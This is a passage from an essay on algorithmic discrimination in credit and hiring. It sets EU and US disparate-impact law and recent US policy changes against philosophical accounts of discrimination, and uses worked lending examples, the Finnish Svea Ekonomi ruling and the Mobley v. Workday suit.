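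In Europe the lender has to justify its rule and explain why it did not use a less harmful one. Courts may also ask whether the disadvantage is out of proportion to the aim, even if no less harmful rule exists. Under Title VII, an employer has to show that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt, but this is hard for someone who cannot inspect the model.

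The EU directives prohibit discrimination based on ethnicity or sex in access to services such as loans, but they prohibit discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only at work. Many member states go further.

The foreword argued that machine learning may make the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination "an illusion". When a model combines thousands of variables, nobody may be able to tell which ones stand in for ethnicity, and the model's users can claim that it is accurate and blind to ethnicity. The distinction matters in EU law because a defendant can generally justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination. Comparing results won't always settle which kind occurred. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, pointed out that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on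 another, so that the effects cancel out in the approval rates.

### Theories of the wrong, applied to a model without attitudes

A delivery company locked a Black courier out of his work account because its face-recognition software failed to recognise him. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, attribute such failures to training data in which marginalised groups are underrepresented. Perhaps nobody at the company wished him ill. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and therefore about whether anyone wrongfully discriminated against him.

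In a 1992 article, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that discrimination is wrong in itself when it rests on bias, a judgement that some people have less moral worth than others. On his account, other discrimination is wrong, if at all, because of its effects on society. A model makes no judgements of worth, so on this account any intrinsic wrong must lie with people. A loan officer who refuses minority applicants out of contempt commits such a wrong. If the bank later trains a model on the officer's decisions without knowing about the contempt, the model repeats the pattern, but the bank has not judged anyone to be worth less.

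Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) covers more cases. For Eidelson, a discriminator fails to respect someone's standing as a person, for example by giving that person's interests less weight than other people's, which can happen through indifference. If the delivery company tested its face check on white couriers and did not bother to test it on Black ones, it disrespected the Black couriers even if it held no view about their worth. The company committed this wrong when it decided what to test.

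Critics object that two couriers may then suffer the same lockout but only one be wronged, depending on deliberations that neither can see. Eidelson can accept this, since an action may be wrong because of its consequences without being disrespectful. But the courier who was not disrespected then has a different and perhaps weaker complaint.

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as less than moral equals from a position of some power or status. Whether an action demeans someone depends on its meaning in its social setting, and the actor need not intend it. An employer who makes Black workers sit apart demeans them even if the reason is administrative convenience. A model's output can also demean people without anyone intending it, as it did in 2015 when Google's photo software labelled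 a picture of two Black people as gorillas.

It is harder to say what a credit refusal expresses when it is based on a thousand small correlations and nobody knows that B's applicants do worse. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raised a related objection about discrimination that stays secret. Hellman can reply that an action has a meaning even without an audience, as an insult does when the victim never hears it, but this reply is weaker when nobody has noticed the pattern. Hellman later added a separate reason against some indirect discrimination, a duty not to compound earlier injustice. If B's applicants earn less because employers discriminated against them, a lender that refuses them for their low incomes adds to that injury. The duty makes the lender responsible for what it does with the results of other people's wrongs, which some critics consider too much to ask of a private business.

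Lippert-Rasmussen himself argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that discrimination is wrong when and because it harms people, and that harm to those who are already badly off counts for more. On this view, it does not matter that the model has no attitudes. The courier lost earnings, and the company can be criticized because it could have prevented the loss.

The harm account has difficulty with discrimination that does no damage. Suppose a racist landlord turns a woman away, and she finds a better flat the same afternoon. She seems to have been wronged even though she ended up better off. Lippert-Rasmussen can condemn the landlord's character, but many people would say the landlord wronged *her*. Defenders of the account also need a baseline for measuring harm. If the invented lender's clerks used to approve only 20% of group B, the model has improved matters for B as a whole. Defenders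 can call its refusals harmful only by comparing them with what a fair or better model would do, and the idea of harm alone does not supply that standard.

Sophia Moreau argued in 2010 that discrimination takes away a freedom people are entitled to, that of deciding how to live without having to treat traits such as their skin colour as disadvantages. A Black courier considering work with the delivery company has to take into account the chance that its camera will not recognise him, while a white courier does not. The company has restricted his freedom whether or not anyone intended it, so Moreau could treat direct and indirect discrimination as versions of the same wrong. In *Faces of Inequality* (2020) she added two further wrongs, subordination and the denial of basic goods.

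Many traits bring disadvantages that people have to accept, as poor eyesight does for someone who wants to be a pilot. Critics therefore say that Moreau first needs a theory of which disadvantages are unfair, and that this theory would mostly explain why discrimination is wrong. Moreau answers that one must weigh the freedom against other people's interests, such as passengers' safety. The necessity test in law requires much the same weighing, so this may be a strength of the account for legal purposes. The account is less convincing for a loan applicant who did not know that the lender's model would count against her group, and so could not have treated her ethnicity as a disadvantage when she made her plans.

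### Whether privacy invasions are the same kind of wrong

A person may also object to what an organisation believes about them, even before it acts on the belief. In *Analogous Wrongs*, Schneider (2024) defined direct discrimination as disadvantageous treatment for a particular kind of illicit reason, one related to traits such as race or gender. By analogy, Schneider proposed that someone violates another's privacy by coming to know or believe something about them for illicit reasons.

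Suppose the invented lender infers from an applicant's shopping that she is pregnant, and then approves her loan. A discrimination claim would fail because she was not treated worse. On Schneider's view, she may still have a complaint about the lender's belief. This view connects two objections from the discussion of medical records, one to the source of the data and the other to the ground of the decision, because both become objections to reasons.

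The analogy is harder to apply when no person forms the belief. A lender's model may raise an applicant's score because of a pattern in her purchases without ever representing her as pregnant, and the lender's employees may never learn that she is. To keep the analogy, one would have to attribute the belief to the lender as an organisation, or say that the wrong arises only when someone reads the inference.

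Schneider also found that privacy can prevent discrimination in practice under certain conditions. A landlord who does not know a tenant's religion cannot reject her for it. But relying on privacy may further burden people who already face discrimination, for example if the tenant has to conceal her faith while others can talk freely about theirs. Moreau would probably count that concealment among the burdens from which discrimination law should free people.

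### The federal retreat in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A president cannot repeal a statute, but federal agencies write the detailed rules under many statutes and decide which cases to pursue.

The largest change in credit law came in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its results. Under the new rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow claims based on this test. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

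The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the Act, which forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other grounds. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under statutes whose text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset. The CFPB found no such language in the Act. The effects test had rested on congressional reports, including one from 1976 that allowed courts to consider the effects of a creditor's practices, but the CFPB gave these reports less weight than the text.

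Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*. They also noted that courts must consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. But a lender can also violate the Act unintentionally by failing to send a required notice, which weakens the second argument. One federal appeals court has held that the Act permits disparate-impact claims, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

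Fair-lending groups and two firms that test for bias sued in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July 2026, and the parties will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. For now, an applicant refused by the invented lender in the United States can rely on the federal credit regulation only if the lender meant to discriminate. Mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

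The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, told its field offices on 15 September 2025 to close every investigation of a disparate-impact complaint by the end of the month, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency also withdrew guidance on how AI tools could breach disability law, and cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and economists who would have analysed disparate-impact cases.

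In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel challenged the constitutionality of the EEOC's long-standing reading of Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, as the law firm Husch Blackwell described in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The department had already removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money, and Harvard EELP, a law school programme, noted that it did so without inviting public comment.

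None of this changes Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, as the National Law Review pointed out. But they may have less evidence, because the EEOC has voted two to one to advance a plan to stop collecting employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces. Seyfarth Shaw reported that the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, defended such data as necessary for disparate-impact analysis.

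### Should liability require intent?

Intent is hard to prove even when a person makes the decision, and when a model makes it, there may be no intent at all. Many commenters on the credit rule feared that applicants would have no remedy against automated lending. An effects test can also expose intent hidden behind a neutral rule.

Another reason for liability applies even if every lender is honest. The test makes organisations look for rules that serve them equally well and exclude fewer people, such as using rent records in the lending example. Lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers, as one industry group answered, but they seldom find out which of the people they refused would have repaid.

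Opponents worry most that the threat of liability leads organisations to discriminate on purpose. The CFPB feared that lenders would try to avoid disparities by considering race or sex when designing their policies. Commenters replied that the agency had given no example of a lender doing so, and some added that loan applicants do not compete for a fixed number of places. But the problem has arisen in employment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, since it lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

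A lender can avoid New Haven's position by comparing models before it scores anyone. This way, the lender uses information about groups to choose a rule but applies the same rule to every applicant. Some opponents would still object that the lender chose the rule because of its racial effects.

Lenders also complained that examiners measured disparities inconsistently, and the CFPB thought that fear of disparate-impact liability might deter cheaper or more innovative products. One commenter maintained that there is no clear evidence that such liability widens access to credit, while consumer groups cited cases in which it had exposed discrimination.

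The defence of necessity largely answers the further concern that it is unfair to blame a lender for a gap it did not create, because the lender is liable only if it could have achieved its aim with less disadvantage. US law already treats such liability as less serious in one respect, since Title VII allows punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Someone who accepts Alexander's account could therefore support the liability as a regulation against avoidable barriers without calling every breach discrimination. On Moreau's account, and on Lippert-Rasmussen's where the rule does harm, the lender itself may have committed the wrong.

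### State law and the claim against Workday

State law now matters more. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* named California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as having strict rules of their own. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas including lending, hiring and housing. After businesses objected to its burdens, the legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026. In May 2026, lawmakers replaced it with a narrower law that concentrates on notice, explanation and human review and is due to apply from January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care that had made the Act unusual, but Colorado's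 ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to automated decisions.

*Mobley v. Workday* may do more than any other case to clarify who is responsible for a biased model. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued the company in California in 2023 after, he says, it rejected him for job after job. Other applicants over forty joined the suit and said they had submitted hundreds of applications, almost always without getting an interview.

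Mobley's claims went forward as disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability, so he and the others do not have to prove that Workday meant to exclude anyone. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants who choose to join. The group could be very large. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday told the court that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

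Workday has tried several times to end or narrow the case. It argued that the federal age discrimination statute protects only employees, not job applicants, but Judge Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive. On 22 June she let claims under California law go ahead as well. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that under this law Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, even if nobody shows that the employer is liable. Judge Lin also allowed a claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, that the tools may screen people out because of signs of medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal her age ruling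 immediately.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The company denies that it does, and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. It also says it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The plaintiffs asked to see the bias-testing data, but a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that lawyer-client confidentiality protects the data (Maatman and colleagues, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The ruling may encourage companies to test, since the results will not automatically be used against them, but the plaintiffs must show the disparity by other means.

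### Germany's draft reform

Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act, which dates from 2006 and implements the EU directives. According to the law firm Loschelder in *Regierungsentwurf zur AGG-Reform* (2026), the government had to act partly because the European Commission had objected to how Germany implemented the rules on sex equality, and partly because two new directives on equality bodies had to be implemented by June 2026. The cabinet adopted its bill in May. Von Stosch reports in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz* (2026) that parliament held a first debate in June and a committee hearing on 5 October.

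The bill would extend the time for bringing a claim from two months to four. It would also give the federal anti-discrimination agency a larger role in court cases and set up a conciliation service there. The GFF (2026), a civil rights organisation, welcomed these measures but complained that the government had done nothing on its own initiative about systemic problems in German discrimination law.

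Algorithmic discrimination is one of the bill's omissions. Lorch and Streitbörger criticised this gap, and a motion in the Bundestag called on legislators to address the new risks of indirect discrimination from automated systems. BAGSO, a federation of senior citizens' organisations, asked for the Act to cover all automated decision procedures.

The existing Act does not exempt a decision because software made it. A courier in Germany who was locked out of work by a face check could therefore already bring a claim without proving intent. But he would have to prove facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifted to the company. Being locked out once might be a technical fault. To show that it was more than that, he would need the software's error rates for Black and white couriers, which the company or its supplier may hold, if anyone has measured them. The longer deadline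 gives him more time to look for this evidence but no new right to obtain it.

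## Judging a person by group statistics

Of the 4,000 applicants whom the invented lender refuses, 2,800 (70%) would have repaid, and the share is the same in both groups. A creditworthy applicant from A can therefore complain on the same ground as one from B, and her complaint has nothing to do with ethnicity. The lender refused her because 30% of the people who resemble her would not have repaid.

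Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to the average of a group because the individual facts are unknown, or hard or expensive to learn. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps wrote about it in 1972 to explain how people can treat groups differently without despising anyone. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, gives the example of an employer who hesitates to promote women because more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. An ambitious woman who has never thought of leaving may object to being judged by her group.

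Sometimes the statistics are wrong, or someone misreads them. In the lending example, 80% of all defaulters (1,200 of 1,500) are in the high-risk band, and a careless manager might conclude that most people in that band default. A lender may also use too broad a class. Hinsch imagines a neighbourhood where many borrowers default but self-employed women seldom do. A lender that uses the neighbourhood's average when it could look up the figure for these women makes a mistake about them. It is harder to say what, if anything, is wrong when the lender has made no such error and the 30% figure is correct.

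### The claim to individual treatment

The complaint can be set out in four steps:

1. Each person has a claim to be treated as an individual.
2. Anyone who applies a profile to a person treats that person as a member of a class.
3. Treating people as members of a class is incompatible with treating them as individuals.
4. So anyone who applies a profile to a person wrongs that person.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejected this argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes his remark that the belief behind it "may not even be plausible". Schauer's reason was that all judgement generalises, even judgement based on what we call individual evidence. Suppose a loan officer ignores the profile and looks at the applicant's own missed payments. Those payments matter only because people who have missed payments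 tend to miss more. An employer's reference is useful for a similar reason. Hinsch adds that "Don't judge me by my group" leads to "Don't judge me by my past", and a lender that accepted both demands would have no evidence left to use.

Everyday cases also count against the argument. Beeghly describes a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket and expects help from a stranger in a uniform. The child judges the stranger by apparent group membership but wrongs nobody. Teachers who mark exams by number instead of by name treat their students as numbers to be fair to them.

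Schauer was right that nobody can avoid judging people as members of classes, but that doesn't make every class an equally fair basis for a decision. A lender can generalise about an applicant from her record of missed payments or from a statistic about her neighbours, but only the record concerns something she did.

### What individual treatment might require

In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) accepted that treating people as individuals is compatible with generalising about them. He based the requirement to treat people as individuals on respect for autonomy, and Beeghly sets out his account as two conditions. First, anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has shaped her own life. Second, a prediction about her choices must not disparage her capacity to make them. An employer who thinks a woman will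 leave her job because women cannot help wanting children breaches the second condition, but one who thinks only that she is somewhat likely to leave does not. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson later described individual treatment as taking due account of a person's "self-defining choices".

On this view, the table of the lender's decisions is not enough to show whether the lender wronged the 2,800. The lender gave weight to what applicants had done if it sorted them by income and past repayments, but not if it sorted them by postcode and ignored the repayment records it held.

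Eidelson's account gives the least protection to people about whom little is known. A newly arrived immigrant has no local credit record of her choices, so the lender may judge her entirely by statistics about others. It is also unclear how much a credit record reveals about choice, since someone who missed three payments after her employer closed down did not define herself by missing them.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a broader definition in 2011, in which treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". On this definition, a lender that ignored relevant group statistics would be treating the applicant less as an individual than one that used them.

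Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, so he doubts that failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself. Beeghly gives another reason for doubt. Someone who picks a cup from her cupboard without considering everything she could know about it has not treated the cup as an individual, but she has not wronged it either. Something other than the unused information must explain why people, unlike cups, have a claim to be treated as individuals.

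Beeghly also imagines a bigot who rides past a gay rights protest on a bus and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect and cannot get off the bus to talk to them, so he may have used all the information reasonably available to him, but he still wrongs them. Beeghly concludes that the complaint of not being treated as an individual applies to only some wrongful stereotyping and always depends on a deeper objection, such as disrespect or harm. The same seems true of loans, where ignoring an applicant's record matters because the refusal harms her or because the lender did not care enough to look.

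### Unreasonable burdens and a fairness index

Hinsch argues that a practice of treating some people worse is wrongful discrimination if it imposes burdens on them that its benefits cannot justify, when their interests count at least as much as anyone else's. The burden can be unreasonable even if the statistics are accurate.

Under the costs assumed earlier, the lender avoids a loss of €800,000 by refusing the high-risk band, or about €286 for each creditworthy person it turns away. Whether this justifies the refusals depends partly on other lenders. A creditworthy applicant who is refused loses only a few hours if she can borrow elsewhere on similar terms, but she cannot borrow at all if every lender buys the same score. An inspector who examined only one lender could not tell which of these was the case.

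Hinsch therefore considers discrimination essentially social, and accepts that if only one employer in town refused to hire women, the refusals would be objectionable but not discriminatory, because the women could easily find work elsewhere. In law, however, a single refusal on the ground of sex is enough for direct discrimination. Hinsch's account is more convincing for widely used scores than for a single prejudiced employer.

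Hinsch also proposes a fairness index for profiles, based on two shares. For the invented lender they are:

- the share of defaulters it refuses, which is 1,200 of 1,500, or 0.80;
- the share of repayers it refuses, which is 2,800 of 8,500, or about 0.33.

Hinsch calls the second share "specificity", a word statisticians normally use for the share of repayers that the lender approves. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the profile's overall accuracy, here 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. A lender that approved everyone or refused everyone would score 0.

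An accurate profile may still be unfair, because the two kinds of error may differ in seriousness. Many people would rather let a guilty person go free than punish an innocent one, but would accept some unnecessary checks on families to protect children from abuse. Hinsch therefore adds a weight, β. If the weight applies to wrongful refusals, the lender's index is 0.80 − 0.33β, which is about 0.14 when β is 2 and −0.19 when β is 3. Once β exceeds about 2.4, approving everyone scores better than using the profile.

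Hinsch argues that missed defaulters should count in a measure of fairness because a refused applicant who would have defaulted can point to the 300 defaulters who got loans and call the selection arbitrary. This complaint is weaker than that of a refused applicant who would have repaid, because the lender correctly predicted the default. It is stronger when a profile identifies very few of the people it is meant to find, for instance if a tax office penalises one evader in fifty.

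Hinsch acknowledges that the index is only a sketch, and β has to be set case by case. People who disagree about how bad a wrongful refusal is will disagree about β, so the index shows where they differ without settling who is right. It also pools all applicants, so it may hide a gap in error rates between A and B.

Hinsch adds a requirement that the index does not capture. Aristotle held that a good judge departs from a general rule when it plainly gives the wrong result in a particular case. Similarly, Hinsch argues, nobody should act on a profile when they know, or could easily find out, that it is wrong about the person being judged. A lender may need to add only one question to the form to find out.

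### The Finnish credit case

In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* gives the fullest account of the case. When the man asked why he had been refused, the company first replied that it did not have to give reasons. It then explained that it had relied on a statistical rating from an outside scoring service, and admitted that such ratings could differ considerably from an applicant's own profile and might seem unfair.

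He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. Svea Ekonomi had checked its own files and the national register of payment defaults and found nothing against him in either. It had not looked into his income or finances. It based his score on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. The scoring system calculated how many people in each group had a poor credit history and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

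The ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The Tribunal prohibited the company from continuing the practice, in a decision that the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates to 21 March 2018. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), a recording from the network of European equality bodies, the Tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds at once. It set a €100,000 fine, payable if the company did not change its policy within six months.

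The Tribunal gave weight to the fact that a different sex or mother tongue would have reversed the outcome. It also objected that the company had not individually assessed the applicant's ability to pay. According to AlgorithmWatch, the ruling still allows a lender to calculate a score for someone without a credit history, but not to base its decision on that score alone. The Tribunal added that nobody can deduce a person's ability to repay from where they live, even with statistics. That claim is doubtful, since default rates may well differ between town and country, but the finding on sex and language does not depend on it.

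Svea Ekonomi defended its method on economic grounds. MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news outlet, quoted the company's country manager, Pasi Väre, as saying that lending always involves an overall assessment and that other firms used similar scoring. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final.

The case gives only limited support to the general claim to individual treatment. Accurate statistics are generally no defence to direct discrimination, so the Tribunal did not have to decide whether an accurate profile built on unprotected traits would also wrong the applicant. It is also unclear how the Tribunal would have ruled if the company had asked about his income and then deducted a few points because he was a man. The ombudsman's office has since said that statistical data must not outweigh individual factors, which seems to allow some use of statistics.

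The company did badly by the standards of the philosophical accounts. It did not use all the information reasonably available, since it could easily have asked about his income. The score also gave no visible weight to his clean record, which was the company's best evidence of how he had handled money. The case fits less easily with Thomas Scanlon's view that discrimination disadvantages members of groups that have suffered widespread denigration and exclusion, because Finnish-speaking men in Finland are hardly such a group. The ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said in a statement published by Equinet that the case shows anybody can suffer discrimination.

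Pimiä also called on other lenders to review their methods, but Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2024), found that some consumer lenders still used factors such as sex or native language to assess credit risk. It also found that some lenders did not assess applicants' income adequately.

### A right to reasonable inferences

An applicant who belongs to no protected group, or who loses points for something other than a protected ground, needs a different kind of protection. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European law gives people a fair amount of control over the data an organisation collects about them, but very little over what it infers from that data. They call these inferences "economy class" personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has held that data protection law is not meant to ensure accurate decisions, and that people disputing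 an assessment must rely on the rules for the sector concerned.

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would cover "high-risk" inferences. These include inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or are likely to do so. They also include predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions, as a credit score does. Before using such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to justify three things:

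- **The data.** Why are they an acceptable basis for an inference? A lender would have to defend using someone's mother tongue or the way they click through a website.
- **The inference.** Why is it relevant to this decision, and acceptable for this purpose? A predicted default is clearly relevant to a loan, but a predicted pregnancy is not.
- **The method.** Are the data accurate, and is the method statistically reliable?

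The person could then contest the inference. If a company wrongly infers that she owns her home, she can correct it with a document. No document can disprove a prediction that she will default within five years, but she can still argue that the data are irrelevant or incomplete, and offer more. The right would apply even if a human made the final decision.

A similar German provision took effect in 2010 but is no longer in force. It required anyone who calculated a credit score to use a scientifically sound method and relevant data. It also prohibited scores based solely on a person's address and required notifying the person if the address was used at all.

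One objection, defended in Mainz's *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022), is that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. Suppose Jones likes to tell his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, finds in public data that owners of such trucks usually vote Republican, and infers that Jones does too. Jones would rather keep his politics to himself, but it is hard to find a step at which Tim did anything wrong. Mainz compares the principle to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

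The principle is plausible for Tim, who does nothing with his conclusion, but it concerns only privacy. If Tim were a lender and refused Jones a loan because of his politics, Jones could object to the refusal without objecting to the inference. Mainz also allows that companies have obtained much of their data illegitimately, and the principle does not justify inferences from such data. The principle therefore weakens Wachter and Mittelstadt's case for deriving the new right from privacy more than it weakens the case for having such a right.

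Businesses also have objections. Svea Ekonomi's country manager held that no outside body should define a lender's criteria, and companies can invoke trade secrets, intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter protects. Wachter and Mittelstadt concede that a successful argument would not oblige the organisation to change its inference or its decision, since the right is meant to start a dialogue. An applicant might therefore win the argument and still not get the loan.

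The proposal also leaves "acceptable" largely undefined. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that nobody can successfully contest a decision unless it breaks some standard. To set one, they suggest weighing the damage to privacy or reputation against the expected benefit, and they do not want companies to do this alone. The outcome of hard cases will depend on the standard this process produces.

### An accurate prediction from an unchangeable fact

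Suppose the invented lender finds a default rate of 30% among applicants whose parents went bankrupt, and 10% among other applicants with the same income. The data are correct and the method is sound, but an applicant whose father went bankrupt when she was nine can do nothing to change his bankruptcy.

A parent's bankruptcy is at most a sign of what the lender wants to know, and an applicant with a bankrupt father may have everything a borrower needs. This objection differs from the argument that the lender's use of the bankruptcy is unfair because the applicant cannot change it. Wachter and Mittelstadt note the standard difficulty with that argument, which is that people cannot change their talents either, yet employers legitimately choose among applicants by talent. The first objection does not apply to talent, because talent is part of what an employer is looking for.

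Lippert-Rasmussen's definition has the uncomfortable result that treating her as an individual seems to require the lender to use the bankruptcy if it can easily get that information, because it is relevant. Eidelson's account is more helpful, because the bankruptcy reveals nothing about her own choices. If she has repaid two earlier loans on time, the lender must give weight to that. If it does so and still refuses her, Eidelson's condition about her record offers no further objection.

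Hinsch's test probably best explains why it matters that she cannot change the fact. Someone refused for missed payments can pay on time for two years and apply again, but this applicant will face the same deduction whenever she applies to a lender that uses the variable. The lender gains no more by refusing her than by refusing someone else with a 30% risk, but her burden is heavier and lasts longer. The deduction therefore needs a stronger justification, though not an absolute ban. It may be tolerable for a small loan that many lenders are willing to make, but it is much harder to defend for a mortgage, where a refusal may affect where she can live.

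### What more individual data would buy, and what it would cost

Hinsch is fairly optimistic about computers because a model that handles many variables can replace crude classes with finer ones. A colleague in Shanghai told Hinsch that he would rather have a computer than a possibly corrupt bank manager screen his loan application.

With better data, such as the rent records considered earlier, the invented lender could approve the 1,000 people in B's high-risk band whom the records show to be safer. Of these, 950 would repay, so the number of creditworthy applicants it refuses would fall from 2,800 to 1,850. Hinsch's index, with both errors weighted equally, would rise from 0.47 to about 0.55.

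The estimated risk for the other 2,000 people in B's high-risk band would rise from 30% to 42.5%, because 850 of them would default, although nothing about them had changed. The 1,150 who would have repaid would find it harder to borrow from anyone who saw the new figure. More data would not eliminate such errors either, because many defaults follow from events that happen after the borrower applies, such as an illness or the loss of a job. Hinsch also warns that additional data usually contain more irrelevant detail, which can obscure the patterns that matter.

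How much privacy an applicant loses depends on what the lender asks for. The Finnish company could have asked only for the applicant's income. A central register collects more. Finnish lenders must now report the loans they grant to a "positive" credit register, which covers ordinary loans as well as defaults. In March 2026 FIN-FSA ordered one lender, Nanolaina, to supply its data or face a fine of €10,000, plus €5,000 for each additional full month. Such a register lets a lender see what an applicant already owes instead of guessing from her age or address, but it also records the debts of people who have never missed a payment. Continuous access to bank transactions or a phone's location would reveal far more, including matters that have nothing to do with credit.

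A lender could limit the intrusion by asking for extra records only from applicants it would otherwise refuse. The invented lender would then ask 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Most people in B would have to hand over their rent payment records to have a chance at a loan, which most people in A would get without doing so.

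## Proxies and inferred traits

A lender that deletes ethnicity from its files may still refuse people loans because of it. Other facts about an applicant, such as her address or first language, may correlate so closely with her ethnicity that the lender's software can use them in its place. A feature that stands in for another trait is called a proxy.

### The postcode example

A model with a single variable shows how this works. It uses the lending example's 5,000 applicants per group, without the risk bands. Suppose that 80% of B and 20% of A live in the north of the city. Suppose also that default depends only on group, so that 10% of A's applicants and 20% of B's default wherever they live.

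| District | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Defaults in A | Defaults in B | Default rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 800 | 18% |
| South | 4,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 12% |

The lender has deleted ethnicity from its data and knows only each past borrower's postcode and whether they repaid. Its software correctly finds that 18% of borrowers default in the north and 12% in the south. If the lender's cut-off is 15%, it will refuse everyone in the north, where 80% of group B and 20% of group A live.

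Postcode predicts default here only because it predicts group. A's default rate is 10% in both districts and B's is 20% in both, so an applicant's address adds no information about her risk once her group is known. If the lender had used ethnicity openly, it would have refused all of B and none of A. By using postcode, it instead refuses the 1,000 members of A who live in the north, whose risk is only 10%, and lends to the 1,000 members of B who live in the south, whose risk is 20%.

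The lender could delete postcode too, but then it would have no data to distinguish between applicants and would assign everyone the average risk of 15%. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses a similar example of a bank and draws its explanation of the problem from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where other data already indicate whether a person belongs to a protected group. Those data are often also relevant to the decision, so removing them makes decisions less accurate.

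Real lenders use many more features, so deleting one may achieve very little. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model without access to a predictive trait will use less obvious substitutes. An insurer's model that is barred from using genetic tests or family history could use viewing habits, spending and location data instead. They consider this inevitable wherever no permitted data capture the trait's predictive power more directly.

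### Three definitions of proxy discrimination

Hardly anyone defends a lender that refuses applicants from the north in order to exclude group B. The standard historical case is redlining, in which American financial firms refused to serve neighbourhoods that were mainly Black. For a long time, "proxy discrimination" meant this kind of intentional exclusion. People disagree about a lender that has never thought about group B and uses postcode because it predicts repayment.

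By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, this lender discriminates by proxy too. The definition requires that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does so. One test is whether the feature stops predicting the outcome once the model takes the protected trait into account. Postcode does, so the lender meets the definition without knowing it.

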